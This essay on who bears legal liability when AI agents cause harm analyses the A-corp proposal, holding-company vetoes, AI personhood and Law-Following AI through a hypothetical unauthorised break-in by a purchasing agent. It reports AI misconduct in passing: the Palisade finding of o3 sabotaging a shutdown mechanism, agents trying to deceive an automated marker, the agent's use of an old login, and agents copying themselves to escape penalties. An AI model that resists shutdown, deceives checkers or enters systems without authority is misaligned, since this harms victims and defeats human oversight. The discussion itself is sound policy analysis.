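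### From a broken rule to a claim for damages

A company that breaks a regulation does not automatically owe the victim compensation. The AI Act provides for fines but gives injured people no claim of their own, and only California's Attorney General can seek the civil penalties under SB 53. A breach can still help a claimant in several ways.

In many American states, breaking a safety statute without an excuse counts as negligence in itself, if the statute was meant to protect people like the claimant from that kind of accident. Courts have long insisted on that condition. In the English case *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner carried sheep without the pens that the law required, and a storm washed them overboard. Pens would have saved the sheep, but their owner lost the claim because Parliament had required pens to stop disease from spreading. A supplier that relied on SB 53 would face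 the same objection, since that statute is about catastrophes.

Claimants may fare better under German law, where a person who breaches a statute intended to protect others can owe them damages, including for purely financial loss if the statute protects against it. It is unsettled which of the AI Act's duties qualify. In European product liability claims, breach of a relevant safety rule can lead a court to presume that the product was defective.

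Voluntary guidance can also be evidence of what a reasonable business would do. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) cites the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's warning that conduct considered reasonable care today may look negligent once industry standards become firmer. The supplier could use the CISA and IMDA guidance to argue that the wholesaler should have removed its agent's unneeded login. Guidance doesn't establish that the wholesaler owed the supplier a duty to prevent financial loss, so the supplier would still have to prove that separately.

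A company's own promises may be the easiest standard to enforce. If a developer publishes the safety framework that SB 53 requires and then ignores it, a claimant can point to precautions the developer itself thought necessary. The FTC could also treat a false safety claim as deceptive, as it did with DoNotPay's claims about its AI service.

The CISA guidance was at most a few weeks old when the wholesaler handed over its logins in May 2026, and many careful businesses would not have read it by then.

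## Should the agent itself be made answerable?

Every rule described so far places its duties on people or companies. If the wholesaler and the developer both took reasonable care, the supplier may have to bear its $80,000 loss. If an agent's owner has vanished, a victim may have nobody to sue. Some writers would therefore make the agent itself answerable. One way is to give it limited legal personality, so that it can own property and pay damages. Another is to place legal duties on it without giving it any rights. Opponents of both ideas want people and companies to keep all the responsibility.

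### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", a new legal status under which they would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. The Commission did not take up the idea. Drawing on a 2020 study by Bertolini, Brensing (2026) writes in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* that the proposal failed because it was too broad, its safeguards for accountability were weak, industry objected to the legal uncertainty, and nobody had worked out how it would operate in practice.

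A duty to pay for damage is also worth little unless whoever owes it has money. More recent proposals try to solve this problem through company law.

### A company run by AI systems

Arbel and colleagues propose the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, to connect agents' acts to people and to sort agents into units that the law can penalise separately. It would work like this:

1. People set up the A-corp, and a public record names them as its owners.
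2. The A-corp holds money and other property in its own name. It can make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners normally risk only what they have put in.
3. An AI manager receives a secret digital key. Anything signed with the key is legally the A-corp's act.
4. The manager issues limited certificates to other agents. One agent might have permission to spend up to $100, and another only to read certain settings.
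5. A bank or seller checks an agent's certificate against a public registry before dealing with it.
6. If an agent causes harm, the victim can sue the A-corp and collect from its property.

The A-corp could not argue that one of its agents had acted outside the scope of its work, because the law would not recognise the agent as separate from the A-corp. The owners could also be liable beyond their investment if they ordered the wrongdoing, mixed the A-corp's money with their own, or gave it too little money to operate responsibly.

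Arbel and his co-authors expect many businesses to insist on certificates voluntarily, but they think registration should eventually be compulsory. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car cannot check its certificate first, and some traders would rather not know whom they are dealing with. Agents that take economically significant actions would therefore have to belong to an A-corp, and businesses would have to check that they did. A milder version of the rule would apply only to high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare.

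One argument for going beyond human liability compares AI agents with employees. Suppose a Walmart employee committed murder and the law could punish only Walmart. Managers often cannot foresee such a crime, while the employee can prevent it by not committing it. Arbel and his co-authors argue that AI agents increasingly make decisions that no person reviews, so penalties should reach the agents too.

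### Would losing money change what an agent does?

The comparison works only if penalties affect agents as they affect employees. Arbel and his co-authors reason that an agent needs resources, above all computing power, for almost any goal, so an A-corp's agents can achieve less if a court takes its money. An AI manager should therefore share its key only with agents that pursue the same goals, much as a company's founders choose partners they trust. Managers that choose badly will see their A-corps run out of money and close, so the A-corps that survive should be fairly coherent. The theory requires agents to adjust their behaviour when the consequences change, but not to feel fear.

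There is little direct evidence for this. The paper links to an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the expected legal penalty changes. The simulation shows that models can take account of a penalty presented to them, but not that an agent would still do so in its 400th session, with two standing goals and months of notes to read. The paper also describes experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told they were the only copy and would never run again. These results suggest that a threat to an agent's operation can change its behaviour, but not in a way a court would want.

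The Hugging Face break-in supports the same conclusion. The threat that an automated marker would fail them stopped the agents from submitting improper answers, but also led them to look for ways to deceive the marker. Penalties can evidently influence agents, but they may encourage agents to hide what they do as well as to take care, and they have little effect on an agent with nothing left to lose.

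Even an agent that weighed costs perfectly would sometimes break the law. Suppose the purchasing agent belongs to an A-corp, the rival's prices would save the A-corp $30,000, and a court would award the supplier $80,000 if the break-in were discovered. If the A-corp has at least $50,000 of its own, it can pay the full award, so the break-in loses money on average once the chance of being caught exceeds 37.5%. If it has only $20,000, it can pay at most $50,000, including the $30,000 it saved, so the chance of being caught must exceed 60%. If it has nothing, it can lose only what it gained, so even a 90% chance of being caught would not deter it.

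The result depends on how much money the owners leave in the A-corp, and they have good reason to leave little. Trading partners might insist on more, but the supplier in the purchasing case never agreed to deal with the agent. Arbel and his co-authors acknowledge in a footnote that owners might withdraw all the assets to stop an AI from spending them on its own aims. An agent has less reason to protect money that its owner can remove at any time. Compulsory insurance would help victims, but it would also weaken the penalty meant to influence the agent.

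Market competition won't fully correct these problems. It removes an A-corp only after the A-corp runs out of money, by which time somebody may have been hurt, and it rewards A-corps that break the law without being caught.

Another objection is that A-corps would give badly aligned AI systems resources to misuse later. Arbel and his co-authors reply that such systems would seek resources anyway, and that courts can more easily seize property held by a registered company. They add that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money if AI systems came to control much of the economy. Both replies hold only if the property stays where courts and tax authorities can reach it.

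### A parent company with a veto

Brensing proposes a structure that would need no new kind of company. An AI system runs the daily business of an ordinary limited company, which can own assets and make contracts. A holding company owns and directs that company. A person controls the holding company, which can veto the AI system's decisions or shut the system down.

The operating company's articles of association would limit what the AI system may pursue. They would ban weapons work, for example, and require quarterly public reports and annual audits. If the company broke the criminal law or persistently departed from its stated purpose, its autonomy would end at once and the holding company would take direct control. The stated-purpose rule suits goals that build up over time unusually well, because an auditor could compare the agent's current work with a fixed text instead of with last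 month's notes.

Brensing is developing a pilot in Cyprus that would give half of its net profits to research, legal work and political advocacy, including advocacy for the possible recognition of artificial entities. The pilot is therefore partly a campaign for a wider change in the law, which people who like the veto might not support.

The structure's main weakness is the assumption that the holding company bears "ultimate legal liability". A parent company does not normally have to pay its subsidiary's debts, and the parent's owner has a further layer of protection. Brensing replies that courts can disregard these layers when somebody uses them to evade legal obligations. But courts usually do so only in cases of abuse, and an honest owner whose agent did something unexpected may not have abused the structure. A written guarantee from the holding company would be more reliable.

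### When the owner has died or disappeared

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, considers an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, the agent keeps running, and years later it harms somebody. The researchers treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can split up to solve practical problems. On this view, an agent could be sued and penalized without being conscious or having the right to vote.

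One proposal is modeled on maritime law. A court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim, even if the ship's owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Under the proposal, a court could similarly seize an agent's operating funds or stop its software from running.

A simpler rule would require every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor. The researchers think this wouldn't be enough, because some sponsors will die or hide, and others will argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. Legislators could deal with the second problem by making sponsors liable regardless of what they foresaw, but they can do little about a sponsor nobody can find.

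The researchers borrow from Roman law to make sure there is money to seize. Roman owners could give slaves a separate fund for doing business and limit their own liability to its value. An agent might likewise need registered capital or insurance before it could trade. Copying is a harder problem, because a penalised agent might duplicate itself and get new credentials, much as dishonest directors close an indebted company and open another. One remedy is a permanent identity with money at stake. Another is to make copies inherit the original's record and to penalise the agents that supervised it. Companies that supply language models could also refuse to serve agents without a valid registration.

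A ship is easier to seize than an agent because there is only one of it and it has to dock somewhere. To stop an agent that runs in several countries, a court would need help from banks and cloud companies. If those companies can freeze its accounts and switch off its servers, it is not obvious why the agent must first be a legal person. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, describes lawsuits against things as really about people's legal relations with those things. On that reading, the law of ships is a precedent for seizing an agent's property without giving the agent legal personality.

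### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues would instead make agents "legal actors". The law would treat an agent's acts as its own and place duties on it, but would not have to give it rights. The law already does roughly the reverse with young children, who have rights but few duties. They argue that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, it would be reasonable to require the knife to retract its blade. An AI agent can already read laws and, to some extent, adjust its conduct to them.

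O'Keefe and his co-authors want developers to design agents that refuse illegal actions, even when a user orders them, at least where the stakes are high. They worry most about government, because officials with obedient software could carry out unlawful orders that human employees might refuse. They also acknowledge that the main historical examples of beings with legal duties but no rights were enslaved people, a disturbing precedent that they do not offer as a model.

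An agent without property cannot pay a fine, so its duties would be enforced against people instead. O'Keefe and his co-authors consider those who develop, possess, deploy or use an agent. If an agent broke the law, a victim might sue its deployer for using one that was not designed to obey the law. A legislature could also let victims claim purely financial losses when an agent acted criminally. Before deployment, a regulator might require the agent to reach a minimum score on a test of how well it follows the law. O'Keefe and his co-authors favour such tests most strongly for government agents in high-risk roles, and are unsure what private businesses should have to do.

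They would not rely on lawsuits alone, because unlawful behaviour may be hard to detect, causation may be hard to prove, and a defendant may be unable to pay. Tests also have weaknesses, since an agent could do well on written legal questions and still break the law at work. The reruns of the UK AI Security Institute's July exercise showed that a model's answers about harm can be a poor guide to its conduct. For a test to be useful, testers would have to observe what the agent does over a long task, preferably with some saved notes and a target it cannot meet honestly.

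The law can also be unclear. Whether using the old login was a crime depends on what access the supplier had left in place, and judges might disagree about that. O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest that agents could consult lawyers in hard cases. That would be sensible before an agent enters another company's system, but a business would soon tire of an agent that consulted them about every order.

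### The case for leaving responsibility with people

Gervais and Nay think courts can already do most of this without changing an agent's legal status. Under their five-factor test, the people behind an agent would be responsible for its conduct, so the agent would not need property or duties of its own.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant object to personality more directly. According to Brensing, they argued in 2017 that companies would use it mainly to shift responsibility onto artificial entities. If the agent had no money, a business could avoid paying by making it the defendant. Brensing accepts that this danger is real but says it comes from schemes that replace human accountability, whereas the holding company keeps a person in charge. This answers the concern about control better than the concern about money, because a person can be in charge of a company without owing its debts.

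Several American states have rejected personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws might not prevent an A-corp, because the legal person would be the company, not the AI systems running it. Arbel and colleagues point out that Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise some organisations that people govern through software. Delaware, however, requires a corporation's directors to be human.

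Pope Leo XIV made a moral argument for the same position on 30 October 2026, when he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, 2026). He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight.

Supporters of the other proposals can partly answer the Pope's concern. An A-corp's owners would be on a public record, so they might be easier to find than the people behind many agents today. O'Keefe and his co-authors say that giving agents duties would clarify that developers and users are responsible for creating and directing a new kind of actor. But identifying an owner doesn't resolve the Pope's concern if limited liability protects that owner from paying.

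Agents could also be registered without being given legal personality. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering each agent as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or company. While the agent worked, software would check its acts against its permissions and the relevant law, and the responsible person could withdraw the agent's authority. This would provide much of the A-corp's traceability while leaving the owner fully exposed to claims. It would not stop people from running unregistered agents, and the paper warns that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

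### Two test cases

The proposals have quite different effects on the purchasing case and on an agent whose owner nobody can trace:

| Proposal | The purchasing case | An agent with no traceable owner |
|---|---|---|
| A-corp | The supplier can sue the A-corp itself, but only for what it owns | A registered agent has a named owner; businesses must refuse unregistered ones |
| Brensing's two companies | Similar, with a holding company that can stop the agent | The holding company takes control, if somebody still runs it |
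| Pragmatic view | Little change, because the wholesaler is easy to find | A court seizes the agent's funds or stops it from running |
| Law-Following AI | The supplier may get a new claim against the wholesaler or developer | Any claim is against the developer or whoever possesses the model |
| Human responsibility only | The wholesaler and developer remain the possible defendants | The victim has nobody to sue unless a registry reveals the owner |

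If the purchasing agent belonged to an A-corp, the supplier would gain an extra defendant. The break-in would be the A-corp's own act, so the supplier would not have to show that anybody had supervised the agent badly. A court might still have to decide whether a company run by software had intended the break-in. The supplier could still sue whoever carelessly left the old login among the agent's files.

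The seller with the two-year contract might do worse than under existing law. The contract would bind the A-corp and not the wholesaler, and a thinly funded A-corp might not last two years. But the seller could check the registry before signing. If the agent's certificate covered only orders up to $10,000, the contract would fail the check and the dispute would never arise. The supplier's system could also refuse an old login that came without a current certificate. The registry would provide both protections whether or not the agent had legal personality.

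Law-Following AI would help the supplier most if legislators adopted the rule on financial losses, because that rule would remove the biggest obstacle to the supplier's negligence claim. Law-Following AI would do nothing about the contract, because signing a long contract is legal.

If an agent's owner is known to have died, the agent's money probably belongs to the heirs, and a court can deal with them. Legal personality would be more useful if nobody ever knew who the owner was, because a court could then treat the money as the agent's own and use it to pay the victim. A legislature could achieve the same result by letting victims claim abandoned digital funds.

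Preventing harm might work better than either. A registry could cancel an agent's registration unless a living owner or an active company renewed it each year, and banks and cloud providers could then stop serving the agent before it harmed anyone. If an unregistered agent kept running and had no money, its victim would have to rely on insurance or a public compensation fund unless the developer was liable.
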